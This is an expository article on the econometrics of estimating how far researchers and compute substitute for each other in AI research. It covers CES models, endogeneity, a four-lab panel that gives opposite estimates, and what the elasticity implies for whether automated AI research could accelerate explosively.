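# Endogeneity and small-sample problems in estimating how far researchers and compute substitute for each other in AI research

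## The elasticity and the two ways to estimate it

The two main inputs to research at AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are labor and the computing power ("compute") that researchers use to run experiments. Research compute here excludes the compute used for a product's final training run and for serving customers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing lab increases its ratio of compute to labor when the researcher wage, divided by the price of a unit of compute, rises by 1%. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when σ is above 1, and they call the case σ = 1 Cobb–Douglas.

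The value of σ matters more now that AI systems do research work. These systems could quickly multiply the supply of research labor, while new chips and data centers take years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list limited compute for experiments among four frictions that could hold back AI progress after automation, and they call the evidence on this friction mixed. There is little direct evidence on σ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite one attempt to estimate it for AI labs and call its findings inconclusive.

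### The CES function

Most work on the question turns the two inputs into a single quantity, research effort, with a CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is research labor, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so its limit, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, is used there. "Constant" means that σ is the same for a lab with ten chips per researcher as for a lab with ten thousand. This assumption is convenient but may well be false.

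Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and compute stays there while labor grows. Research effort then grows as follows.

| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |
| unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The three cases predict similar results when labor doubles but very different results when it increases a thousandfold. This is a problem for anyone estimating σ, because the data come from modest changes and the interesting forecasts concern enormous ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the same problem with estimates from other industries, because the ratio of labor to capital in those studies often varies only about twofold.

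With equal weights, the ceiling for σ below 1 is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$ times the starting level, which rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing that is often used as a stand-in for AI research, the ceiling is about 5 (Forethought rounds the exponent and gets 6). At σ = 0.83 it is 32. The estimates from the wider economy collected in the note correspond to σ between roughly 0.45 and 0.87, which give ceilings between about 2 and 100. The note's own guess for AI research is higher, between 0.83 and 1, on the grounds that a ceiling below 10 is hard to believe when abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the failing ones early. That guess rests on a judgment about what researchers could do, which no one has measured.

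Whether σ is above or below 1 can determine whether progress becomes explosive if AI systems can do everything that human researchers do while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find better algorithms. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models the rate of improvement in algorithm quality *A* as proportional to $A^{\phi}F^{\lambda}$, where *F* is research effort, φ captures whether past progress makes the next step easier or harder, and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to AI labor, and progress becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. At σ = 1, labor counts only with its weight, 1 − γ, so the condition tightens to φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has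 a ceiling, so progress becomes explosive only if φ > 1. But with φ > 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is just below 1, the ceiling is so high that progress could still speed up a great deal before it stalled.

Some papers use σ for a different quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses it for substitution between research tasks, and he counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments. He finds that uncertainty about this σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs. But he considers only values from 0 to 0.83, so he doesn't test the effect of σ rising above 1, and in his model an explosion remains possible below 1 because AI takes over a growing share of the tasks.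 His result therefore doesn't show that σ for experiment compute is unimportant.

### Estimating σ from prices

A price-based estimate starts from labs' budgets. Whitfill and Wu applied it to four labs and split each lab's decision into two steps. First, the lab decides how much research effort it wants and how much compute to devote to training and to serving users. Then it looks for the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute that delivers this effort. Estimating σ requires only the second step. They also set labor equal to human headcount *H*, assuming that AI systems did not contribute to research labor before 2025. That shortcut fails for later years. Chan and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026.

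Let *w* be the wage and *r* the price of a unit of compute. The lab minimizes *wH* + *rK* while holding *F*(*K*, *H*) at its target. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute, since otherwise the lab could move a dollar across and save money. The relative price therefore equals the ratio of what one more researcher adds to what one more unit of compute adds:

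$$\frac{w}{r}=\frac{\partial F/\partial H}{\partial F/\partial K}$$

Differentiating the CES function gives $(1-\gamma)(F/H)^{1/\sigma}$ for the researcher and $\gamma(F/K)^{1/\sigma}$ for the unit of compute. Research effort *F* cancels from the ratio:

$$\frac{w}{r}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{H}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Raising both sides to the power σ, solving for *K*/*H* and taking logarithms yields the estimating equation:

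$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

The first term on the right is a constant. The estimate of σ is the slope of the line fitted to a plot of the log of the compute–labor ratio against the log of the relative price, with one point for each lab in each year (a "lab-year"). Because *F* has dropped out, this method doesn't require measuring research output.

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, so that *w*/*r* doubles. At σ = 0.5, the lab raises compute per researcher by 41%, but because each unit costs half as much, its compute bill falls by 29% relative to its wage bill. At σ = 1, compute per researcher doubles and the budget split doesn't change. At σ = 2, compute per researcher quadruples and the compute bill doubles relative to the wage bill. So the regression in effect tests whether compute's share of research spending rises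 or falls as compute gets cheaper.

All of this assumes that labs minimize cost at prices the economist knows, and that they adjust their mix of researchers and compute within the period of observation. A lab that cannot get chips at the going rate, or that hires well ahead of need, will have a different mix from the one these assumptions predict. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares are informative even when labs fall short of the cheapest mix, because the shares reflect what the lab believes another researcher or another chip would add. If so, a price-based σ partly measures lab managers' beliefs about substitution, which are probably better informed than anyone else's but can be wrong.

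### Estimating σ from research output

An output-based estimate drops the assumption about budgets and asks directly how much research came out of a given mix. The CES function is awkward to fit in its original form, so economists often replace it with an approximation that Jan Kmenta proposed in 1967. Measure both inputs relative to a reference year and expand the logarithm of the function around the point where they are equal:

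$$\ln F\approx(1-\gamma)\ln L+\gamma\ln K+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma(1-\gamma)\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\left(\ln\frac{K}{L}\right)^{2}$$

One then regresses the log of measured output on log labor, log compute and the squared log of their ratio. The first two coefficients give the weights. The third is negative if the inputs are complements, because a lopsided mix then reduces output more than Cobb–Douglas would predict. It is positive if they are substitutes and zero if the equation is Cobb–Douglas. If some research effort is duplicated, λ multiplies all three coefficients, but one can still recover σ from their ratios. The regression also needs to control for the field's past progress, since ideas may get harder to find.

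The third coefficient changes little with σ. With equal weights, it is −0.125 at σ = 0.5, +0.0625 at σ = 2, and only +0.125 when the inputs are perfect substitutes. When the compute–labor ratio is twice its reference value, the squared term lowers output by about 6% at σ = 0.5 and raises it by about 3% at σ = 2. To tell complements from substitutes this way, an economist has to measure research output with errors smaller than these effects, or find labs whose compute–labor ratios are very far from the reference value.

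Measures of research output in AI are far less precise. A common one is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of this fall for the whole process of developing language models, one of 3.5-fold a year and the other of tenfold. Output-based estimates of the elasticity don't require data on wages or chip prices, or the assumption that labs minimize cost, but they depend on a variable for which specialists' estimates still differ by more than a factor of two.

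### Endogeneity, identification and fixed effects

Both regressions contain an error term, which collects every cause of the outcome that the economist has not measured. Ordinary regression gives the right slope, apart from chance, if these unmeasured causes have no correlation with the explanatory variables. Endogeneity is the case in which they do. For the price-based equation the damage has a simple form. In a large sample the estimated slope settles at

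$$\sigma+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(\ln(w/r),\,u\right)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\ln(w/r)\right)}$$

where *u* is the error term. Whitfill and Wu give an example. An advance that makes AI researchers more productive could push up their wages and, in the same years, let each of them make use of more compute. Wages and compute per researcher would then rise together even if labs never responded to prices at all. The covariance is positive, so the estimate comes out too high, and collecting ten times as many lab-years would only produce the wrong number with more confidence. In the output-based equation the unmeasured causes include talent and good ideas, and a lab that has more of either will probably also hire more people and buy more chips.

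Economists say that σ is identified if only one value of it would be compatible with an unlimited quantity of the data. Suppose we had perfect accounts for a single year in which every lab spent 60% of its research budget on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under cost minimization and constant returns to scale, this share equals the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%, which here is 0.6%. The accounts would still not identify σ, because for any σ one can pick a weight γ that reproduces the 60%. σ governs how the share *changes* when the relative price changes, so identifying it requires the relative price to vary for reasons unrelated to everything in the error term.

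Firm fixed effects address one part of the problem by removing lasting differences between labs. The economist gives each lab its own constant, which amounts to subtracting each lab's average from its data and comparing the lab only with itself in other years. If one lab has always favored compute-intensive projects and has also always paid high wages, an economist who left out fixed effects would mistake this lasting difference for a response to prices. Fixed effects do not remove changes within a lab over time, such as a turn from game-playing systems to language models. They also discard part of the real variation in prices, so measurement error can make up a larger share of what is left.

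### Bias toward 0, toward 1 and toward large values

"Biased" can mean three different things for σ, which are easy to confuse. The table gives an example of each for a true σ of 0.5 and a true σ of 2.

| Error | Estimate if true σ is 0.5 | Estimate if true σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise halves the slope in the price-based equation | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Noise halves the squared-term coefficient in the output-based equation | 0.67 | 1.33 |
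| An unmeasured cause adds 1 to the slope in the price-based equation | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Random error in the measured relative price flattens the slope of the price-based regression. A flat line gives σ = 0, which means perfect complements in the CES function. Pure noise in the price data therefore looks like evidence that labor cannot replace compute at all. The bias is always toward complementarity, and enough noise pushes the estimated σ below 1 even when the true σ is above 1.

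Random error in the inputs of the output-based regression usually shrinks the coefficient on the squared ratio toward zero, and in this regression a coefficient of zero means σ = 1. (The table assumes that the other two coefficients are unchanged.) The error therefore raises the estimate of σ for complements and lowers it for substitutes. By itself it does not move the estimate past 1, so the regression still correctly identifies the inputs as complements or substitutes but understates how far σ is from 1.

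The price-based estimate of σ is biased upward when some unmeasured cause raises compute per researcher in the same years that compute becomes relatively cheap, because the whole increase is then counted as substitution. This bias has no upper limit, so complements can look like substitutes. With the opposite correlation, the estimate is biased downward and can even be negative, which no CES function allows. The output-based equation can also produce very large values, because a small error in the coefficient on the squared term can become an enormous error in σ. With equal weights, a coefficient of 0.0625 means σ = 2, 0.1 means σ = 5, and 0.125 means σ is infinite.

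## The four-lab panel and its two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu fitted the price-based equation to panel data, which track the same labs over time. The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They estimated σ under two models of what researchers need compute for, using the same lab-years, wages and chip prices in both. Labor and compute come out as strong substitutes when the input is raw compute, but as nearly perfect complements when the input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models.

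### Building the panel

Labs don't publish most of the figures the equation requires, so Whitfill and Wu assembled them from outside sources. They converted all prices to 2023 dollars.

For labor they used headcounts from PitchBook, a company data provider, with roughly one figure a year for each lab. PitchBook doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. This doesn't affect the estimate of σ if researchers make up the same fraction of a lab's staff every year, because a fixed fraction only shifts the constant. The growth rates at least look plausible. Cunningham and colleagues note that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year in these data between 2022 and 2024, and the research organization Epoch AI has a similar estimate for frontier labs between 2023 and 2025.

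The compute variable is much weaker. For each lab and year, Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of all the lab's models on Epoch's list of notable models. If a lab released no major model in a year, they used the previous year's figure. They estimated research compute as a third of training compute for every lab and year, because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. They call this the coarsest of their variables.

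The ratio of experimental to training compute is uncertain even for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since that estimate counts any training that did not directly shape a released product as experimental. The slope is unaffected if the one-third figure is off by the same factor every year, but wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

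Whitfill and Wu estimated wages in two ways. For DeepMind in 2014–2023 and OpenAI in 2016–2018, when it was still a nonprofit, they took total staff spending from financial statements and divided it by headcount. This covers 13 lab-years, about half the panel. For the rest, they looked up the salary of a "level III" research scientist in job postings, in news reports and on pay and recruitment sites such as Glassdoor, levels.fyi and China's BOSS Zhipin, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. OpenAI's wage series therefore switches after 2018 from the average cost of all its employees to the pay of one kind of researcher.

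The price of compute is the hourly rent of a GPU, the type of chip on which labs train and run their models, divided by the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do in an hour. A faster chip at the same rent counts as cheaper compute. Whitfill and Wu took rents from Epoch's data, matched each lab to its cloud provider (Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, for example) and guessed which chips it was using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024. Labs also buy many of their chips. The cost of owning a chip would match its rent in a competitive market, but Nvidia's dominance makes this market uncompetitive. Whitfill and Wu cite an Epoch paper that finds prices based on owning and on renting fairly similar anyway.

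The stated years add up to 25 lab-years, but the main regressions have 27 observations. The smaller samples in the appendix show roughly where the extra two belong. DeepMind has 11 observations, which matches its stated years, so neither is DeepMind's. The sample from 2020 on has 16 observations, one more than the stated years give, so one extra observation falls before 2020 and one later. Dropping 2024 removes four observations, as expected, so the later one falls between 2020 and 2023. OpenAI's stated years already cover that period, so the later one must belong to Anthropic or DeepSeek, most likely Anthropic in 2021, the year it was founded. The earlier one is probably OpenAI in 2015, also its founding year. The two observations could matter if they are founding years, because a lab with few employees and hardly any compute is far from its own later average.

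### Raw compute and frontier experiments

The raw compute model is the one from the previous section. In it, a given amount of compute is equally useful for research whether the lab's best model is tiny or enormous. Whitfill and Wu doubted this, because researchers may need to test their ideas on models close to the size of the ones the lab will eventually train. In the frontier experiments model, the input is therefore the number of near-frontier-size experiments that a lab can run:

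$$E=x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

Here *K* is research compute, as before, and *T* is the lab's training compute. The factor *x*, which is at least 1, measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000.

One such experiment costs *rT*/*x*, so cost minimization now ties experiments per researcher to the wage divided by this price. Writing *E* out and collecting terms gives an equation for the compute–labor ratio with one term more than the raw compute version:

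$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{r}+(1-\sigma)\ln T$$

The constant absorbs *x*, as long as researchers have not become better at extrapolating from small runs. At σ = 1 the extra term is zero and the two models are the same. Whitfill and Wu estimated both models with firm fixed effects and took the coefficient on the relative price as σ in each.

The table gives these estimates and the robustness checks they tabulated. Each estimate has two standard errors in parentheses. The first allows for correlated errors within a lab. The second also accounts for error in the data, which they simulated by adding random noise to each variable, in proportion to how uncertain they judged it to be, and estimating σ again.

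| Sample or change | Lab-years | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| From 2020 on | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |

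One main estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the other is more than two below it, even with the larger standard errors. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, so Whitfill and Wu treat the estimate of −0.10 as about zero, which means perfect complements.

### What moved in the data

Over the period, wages rose a lot relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee rose by a larger percentage. With a slope of 2.58, a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute goes with a sixfold rise in compute per employee, so spending on compute triples relative to spending on wages. Spending shifted toward the input that was getting cheaper, as it does when inputs are substitutes.

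The frontier experiments model starts from the same shift in spending but uses a different price. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. In this model, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on an input that was getting more expensive relative to wages, as firms do when they have no good replacement for it. Whitfill and Wu explain the contrast by noting that the fall in the wage share implies a different σ depending on whether the price of the other input was falling or rising.

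The one-third rule complicates this economic interpretation of the second regression. If *K* is always *T*/3, the number of experiments is *x*/3 in every lab-year, so all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from headcount. The outcome in the regression is ln *T* − ln *H* − ln 3, and ln *T* is also an explanatory variable. Rearranging gives a regression of log headcount on the log relative price and log training compute, in which σ is minus the coefficient on the relative price. An estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given size of training run, a 1% higher relative price went with about 0.1% more employees. The apparent near-perfect complementarity reflects the near absence of a link between headcount and prices, and no data on experiments went into it. The regression's R² of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because training compute is on both sides. Whitfill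 and Wu concede in a footnote that they are in effect holding the number of experiments constant, and that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

The regression leaves the coefficient on ln *T* free, although the model requires it to equal 1 − σ. This requirement provides an unused check on the estimate. If σ were −0.10, the coefficient would have to be 1.10, and headcount would have to fall as training runs grew at given prices. But labs hired rapidly while their training runs grew. Under the restriction and the one-third rule, σ is the percentage by which headcount rises when experiments become 1% more expensive relative to wages. Headcount and the relative cost of experiments both rose over the period, so the restricted estimate should be positive. It could still be well below 1, but the impossible negative value looks like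 a result of leaving the coefficient free.

### The robustness checks

Dropping the years before 2020 lowers the raw compute estimate to 1.49, which is less than one standard error above 1. The 11 lab-years removed are all from DeepMind and OpenAI, so the case for strong substitution depends heavily on the early history of two labs, when training runs were tiny by today's standards. The same cut moves the frontier experiments estimate to −0.77. Since σ cannot be negative, this is a sign that something other than substitution is driving the coefficient, or that 16 observations are too few to estimate it precisely, rather than evidence of even stronger complementarity.

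Leaving out 2024, when AI systems may already have contributed to research, changes the estimate little. Restricting the sample to DeepMind, whose accounts supply the wages for ten of its eleven years, also changes it little, so patchy wage data at the other labs did not produce the high estimate. But with simulated data error, the standard error for DeepMind alone is 0.81, which leaves σ = 1 within two standard errors of the estimate.

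The last row of the table most damages the raw compute result. With compute prices calculated differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 on the same 27 lab-years. Because 0.89 is below 1, this row contradicts Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as "qualitatively similar" in every case they tried, with raw compute always giving substitutes. With a standard error of about 0.1, the estimate is compatible with Cobb–Douglas or mild complementarity, but it is very far from 2.58. On the equal-weights formula from the previous section, σ = 0.89 would cap research effort at roughly 325 times its starting level when compute is fixed. That cap leaves plenty of room for acceleration, but Whitfill and Wu find an explosion fairly implausible when σ is below 1.

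The note to that table doesn't describe the new calculation. If the measured price of compute falls faster, the relative price moves further, so the same rise in compute per employee yields a flatter line. To turn 2.58 into 0.89, the log relative price has to move almost three times as far. Counting better algorithms as cheaper compute could do this. If a new algorithm halves the number of operations an experiment needs, the effective price of the lab's compute halves even though chip rents have not changed. When discussing an earlier draft, the two economists tried a correction of this kind, with algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight months. That alone would cut the effective price of compute by about 65% a year, so whether the inputs are classified as complements or substitutes can depend on whether the price series includes algorithmic progress.

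Whitfill and Wu also mention a sample that starts in 2022 and a different wage calculation, but they don't tabulate results for either. Their instrumental-variable version, which uses local wage levels, gives 2.77 and 0.13.

### How the authors read their own results

In the earlier draft, they wrote that they would pick the frontier experiments model if they had to choose. They argued that if the raw compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the coefficient on the relative price, but the coefficient drops from 2.58 to −0.10. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, though they changed their views only modestly. The August 2025 paper keeps the argument about the coefficient but weighs it against the better data behind the raw compute model, and endorses neither model.

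The one-third rule again weakens the argument. The outcome variable is calculated mainly from training compute, so training compute cannot serve as an independent control. If Epoch overestimates one model's training compute, or a lab makes an unusually large run for reasons unrelated to prices, the deviation appears on both sides of the equation. The coefficient on the relative price could then change even if the raw compute model were correct. The draft conceded that if both models are wrong, adding a control can make the bias worse.

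The limitations Whitfill and Wu list include the small number of firms and years, unreliable data, the fact that labs choose both inputs jointly, the CES form, and the treatment of all researchers as equally good. They add that growth in labs' training compute explains much of the variation. Writers who cite the paper don't always make clear that its two models give opposite answers. Tadepalli, for example, cites it for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements research labor, a result that only one of the models produces.

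The "inconclusive" verdict that Cunningham and colleagues gave in September 2026 is partly a self-assessment, because Whitfill and Wu are two of the paper's nine authors. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, had already described the wider debate's data and assumptions as shakier than most people realize. Besides data quality, Cunningham and colleagues cite uncertainty about whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. The two models differ on this point, and the panel is poorly suited to settling it because it has no measure of research compute that can vary independently of training compute.

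## Labs choose researchers and compute together

Managers at an AI lab decide how many researchers to hire and how much compute to buy for them using information that an outside economist doesn't have, such as which ideas look promising, how the last training run went, and how much money investors are about to put in. These factors also affect how much research the lab produces and, if the lab is big enough, the wages and chip prices it pays. An economist who compares inputs with output or with prices can therefore mistake the effect of these factors for the effect of the inputs.

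### Good prospects in the output-based equation

*Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (Marschak and Andrews, 1944) raised this problem for firms in general. *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) explains it by splitting the error term of a production function into two parts. One part, ω, covers everything the firm can see or predict before it chooses its inputs, such as a manager's ability or the expected rainfall on a farm. The other part covers surprises and errors in measuring output. Surprises don't cause the problem, because the firm can't act on them in advance. But a firm that expects a high ω buys more inputs, so the inputs are correlated with the error term.

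At an AI lab, ω might be a new training method that did well in early tests. The lab hires people to work on it, rents more chips and then gets good results. The method would have produced some of those results with last year's staff and chips, but the regression attributes all of them to the added staff and chips.

Levinsohn and Petrin (2003), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, work out the damage for two inputs. Write *k* and *l* for log compute and log labor, and leave the squared term aside for a moment. In a large sample, the estimated coefficient on log compute tends to

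$$\gamma+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(l)\,\mathrm{Cov}(k,\omega)-\mathrm{Cov}(k,l)\,\mathrm{Cov}(l,\omega)}{\mathrm{Var}(k)\,\mathrm{Var}(l)-\mathrm{Cov}(k,l)^2}$$

and swapping *k* and *l* in the fraction gives the error in the labor coefficient. Suppose both true coefficients are 0.5, both logs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and good prospects have a covariance of 0.3 with compute and 0.2 with labor. The estimates are then 0.89 for compute and 0.39 for labor. The labor coefficient comes out too low even though labs hire more when prospects are good. Compute is the better signal of prospects in this example, so among labs with equal compute, the one with more staff tends to have the worse prospects.

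Levinsohn and Petrin expect estimates from short panels to overstate the contribution of the input that responds more to productivity, and usually to understate the contribution of the other. They add that Marschak and Andrews thought the problem might be worst for inputs that firms can adjust quickly. That input is compute at a lab that rents chips by the hour, but it could be labor at a lab with long chip contracts and an aggressive recruiting team.

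These errors in the level coefficients do surprisingly little to σ. Call the two coefficients *a* and *b* and the coefficient on the squared ratio δ. The Kmenta approximation then gives

$$\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}=\frac{2\delta(a+b)}{ab}$$

If the true σ is 0.5 and δ has its correct value of −0.125, the wrong coefficients of 0.39 and 0.89 still give a σ estimate of 0.52. The error in the σ estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether good prospects also distort δ.

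Labs' prospects may bias δ in either direction. If prospects are, on average, a straight-line function of log labor and log compute, the two level coefficients absorb all of the error and δ stays correct. But δ can be biased when labs with very lopsided mixes of labor and compute have unusually good or bad prospects. For example, a lab that makes a breakthrough might rent a huge amount of compute long before it can hire the people to match. Lopsided mixes then go with good results, so δ comes out too high, which biases the estimate toward substitution. The bias is toward complementarity if lopsided mixes go with poor results, as when a struggling lab loses half of its staff while its chip contracts still have two years to run. Levinsohn and Petrin note that economists generally can't determine the direction of these biases when there are more than two explanatory variables.

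Even a small difference in labs' prospects can badly distort the estimate of σ. If labs with double or half the typical compute–labor ratio have prospects worth 5% more output than a typical lab's, the estimate of δ rises by about 0.10. An economist would then report σ above 5 when the true value is 1 (Cobb–Douglas).

Ackerberg and colleagues say that firm fixed effects haven't solved the problem well in practice and often give unreasonably low coefficients on capital. Griliches (1998), in *R&D and Productivity*, finds that fixed effects lower the coefficient on physical capital from 0.46 to 0.18 and raise the one on R&D capital from 0.03 to 0.10 in a panel of 214 American firms that do R&D. The results don't show which pair of estimates is closer to the truth. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, found that economists who tried to avoid the problem had turned to thinner and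 thinner slices of data, which made other problems worse.

Using last year's inputs in place of this year's doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Future output depends on past R&D, but a firm also sets its R&D according to the output it expects, and Griliches doubts that anyone can separate the two effects with a few observations per firm. An AI lab, for example, might hire in 2022 for a project it expects to produce results in 2023.

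A more recent approach infers ω from another of the firm's decisions. Levinsohn and Petrin use purchases of materials or electricity, reasoning that if two factories have equal capital, the one with better prospects will buy more. They applied this to data on 6,665 Chilean manufacturing plants. The method requires that a single number sum up everything the firm knows and the economist doesn't. Ackerberg and colleagues found that if the firm sets its labor using the same information, controlling for capital and electricity may leave no variation in labor from which to estimate its effect. At an AI lab, electricity use largely measures compute itself, and it's hard to think of a better proxy.

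### Why joint growth does not show complementarity

Headcount and compute have both grown quickly at the large labs, but this does not show that each needs the other. A lab whose research budget triples at constant prices will triple both inputs whatever σ is, because under the CES function the cheapest ratio of compute to labor depends only on their relative price. Schrimpf's lecture notes, *Estimating Production Functions*, describe the resulting estimation problem for the Cobb–Douglas case, in which inputs are neither complements nor substitutes. When firms can adjust labor and capital freely, the logs of the two move so closely together that an economist can hardly tell their effects apart.

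Researchers and compute can grow together even when they are strong substitutes and one of them is getting cheaper. Take σ = 2 and a lab that spends equal amounts on researchers and research compute. If the price of compute halves, the cheapest way to do the same amount of research uses 56% fewer researchers and 78% more compute. If the lab instead does four times as much research, headcount rises by 78% and compute sevenfold. Someone who looked only at these growth rates would conclude that the lab can't expand its compute without more staff, even though it has substituted compute for researchers on a large scale. Estimating σ requires comparing the ratio of the inputs with their relative price.

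### Demand and supply shocks in the price-based equation

The price-based equation avoids the original form of the Marschak–Andrews problem because research effort *F*, and anything that multiplies it, cancels out. A lab with brilliant managers, a promising idea or a surge of investment buys more researchers and more compute. But if that advantage makes both more productive in the same proportion, the lab's compute–labor ratio doesn't change at given prices.

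A shock that changes the *relative* usefulness of the inputs does not cancel out. A lab that moves from theory-heavy work to large language models wants more compute per researcher at the same prices. In the CES function, this shift raises the weight γ and ends up in the error term *u*. Such shifts must have been common between 2014 and 2024. A reader of the first draft of the four-lab study argued that the industry had changed too much since 2012 for a single constant to represent each lab over the whole period.

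A relative demand shock biases the estimate only if it is correlated with the relative price, and it will be if the labs' own demand moves prices. To see how much this matters, let $q=\ln(K/H)$ and $p=\ln(w/r)$. Demand is the estimating equation without its constant:

$$q=\sigma p+u$$

Suppliers will provide more compute relative to researchers only if compute becomes more expensive relative to researchers, that is, if *p* falls. Let *s* be the percentage by which relative supply falls when *p* rises by 1%, and let *v* stand for supply shocks, such as a new chip factory:

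$$q=-sp+v$$

Setting the two equal gives the relative price, and putting that price into the demand equation gives the ratio:

$$p=\frac{v-u}{\sigma+s},\qquad q=\frac{\sigma v+su}{\sigma+s}$$

The slope of the regression is the covariance of *q* and *p* divided by the variance of *p*. If the two kinds of shock are independent, with variances $V_u$ and $V_v$, the estimate tends to

$$\frac{\sigma V_v-sV_u}{V_u+V_v}$$

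If all the shocks are to supply, the price moves along the labs' demand curve and the regression gives σ. Demand shocks alone move the price along the supply curve, so the regression gives −*s*, which is unrelated to how research uses the inputs. When both occur, the estimate is an average of σ and −*s*, weighted by each type's share of the total shock variance. If σ is 1.2, *s* is 1 and demand shocks make up a quarter of the variance, the estimate is 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.65. Because this is below 1, an economist would wrongly conclude that the inputs are complements, even with unlimited data.

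This bias is always toward complementarity, so it cannot explain the high estimate that Whitfill and Wu got for raw compute. If demand shocks were 10% of the variance and *s* were 1, their estimate of 2.58 would imply a true σ of about 3. The bias could explain their low estimate, which came from the frontier experiments model. If demand shocks were 55% of the variance, the formula would turn a true σ of 1 into an estimate of −0.10, ignoring the complications from the training-compute control.

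### How much labs' demand can move prices

If labs could hire any number of researchers at the going wage and rent any number of chips at the going price, their demand shocks would not affect prices and there would be no bias. The best available evidence suggests that the supply of researchers, at least, is rigid. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) matched US patent applications from 1970 to 2019 with the stock market's valuation of the patents. When the value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors working in the field rose by only 0.14%. The response was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% after that. Over ten-year periods, which give people time to retrain, it was between 0.12% and 0.3%.

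These figures probably overstate how rigid the supply of researchers is for AI labs. They measure the response to the value of patents, and if a 1% rise in patent value raises inventors' pay by only 0.5%, the response to pay is twice as large. The response also ranges from 2.27 in electronic circuitry to 0.016 in static stores, a patent class for computer memory, so the average is a poor guide to machine learning. A single lab can also hire from its rivals, which makes supply more elastic for each lab but not for the labs as a group. Still, even a response several times as large would leave researcher supply inelastic.

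The effect of rigid supply on the estimate depends on the kind of supply shock. Suppose supply shocks are changes in the suppliers' costs, with a variance of $V_z$ in terms of the relative price. When supply is rigid, a change in cost barely alters the quantity, so $V_v=s^2V_z$ in the formula above. Take σ = 1.2 again and let $V_z$ be three times $V_u$. With *s* = 10, the estimate is 1.16, close to the true value. With *s* = 1, it is 0.65. With *s* = 0.14, as if the supply of chips were as rigid as the supply of inventors, it is −0.07, which an economist would read as perfect complementarity.

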